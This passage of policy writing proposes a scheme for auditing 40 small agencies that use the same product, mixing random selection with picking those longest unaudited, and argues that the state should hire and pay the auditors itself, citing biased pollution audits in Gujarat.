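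External audits are expensive for small agencies. If 40 agencies use the same product, the state could audit eight of them each year and share the lessons with all 40. Choosing the eight at random would give every agency a reason to stay prepared, but each would have about a one-in-three chance of going five years without an audit. The state could instead choose four at random and the other four from those that have gone longest without an audit. It should choose and pay the auditors itself, because auditors in Gujarat underreported pollution when the plants they audited chose and paid them.
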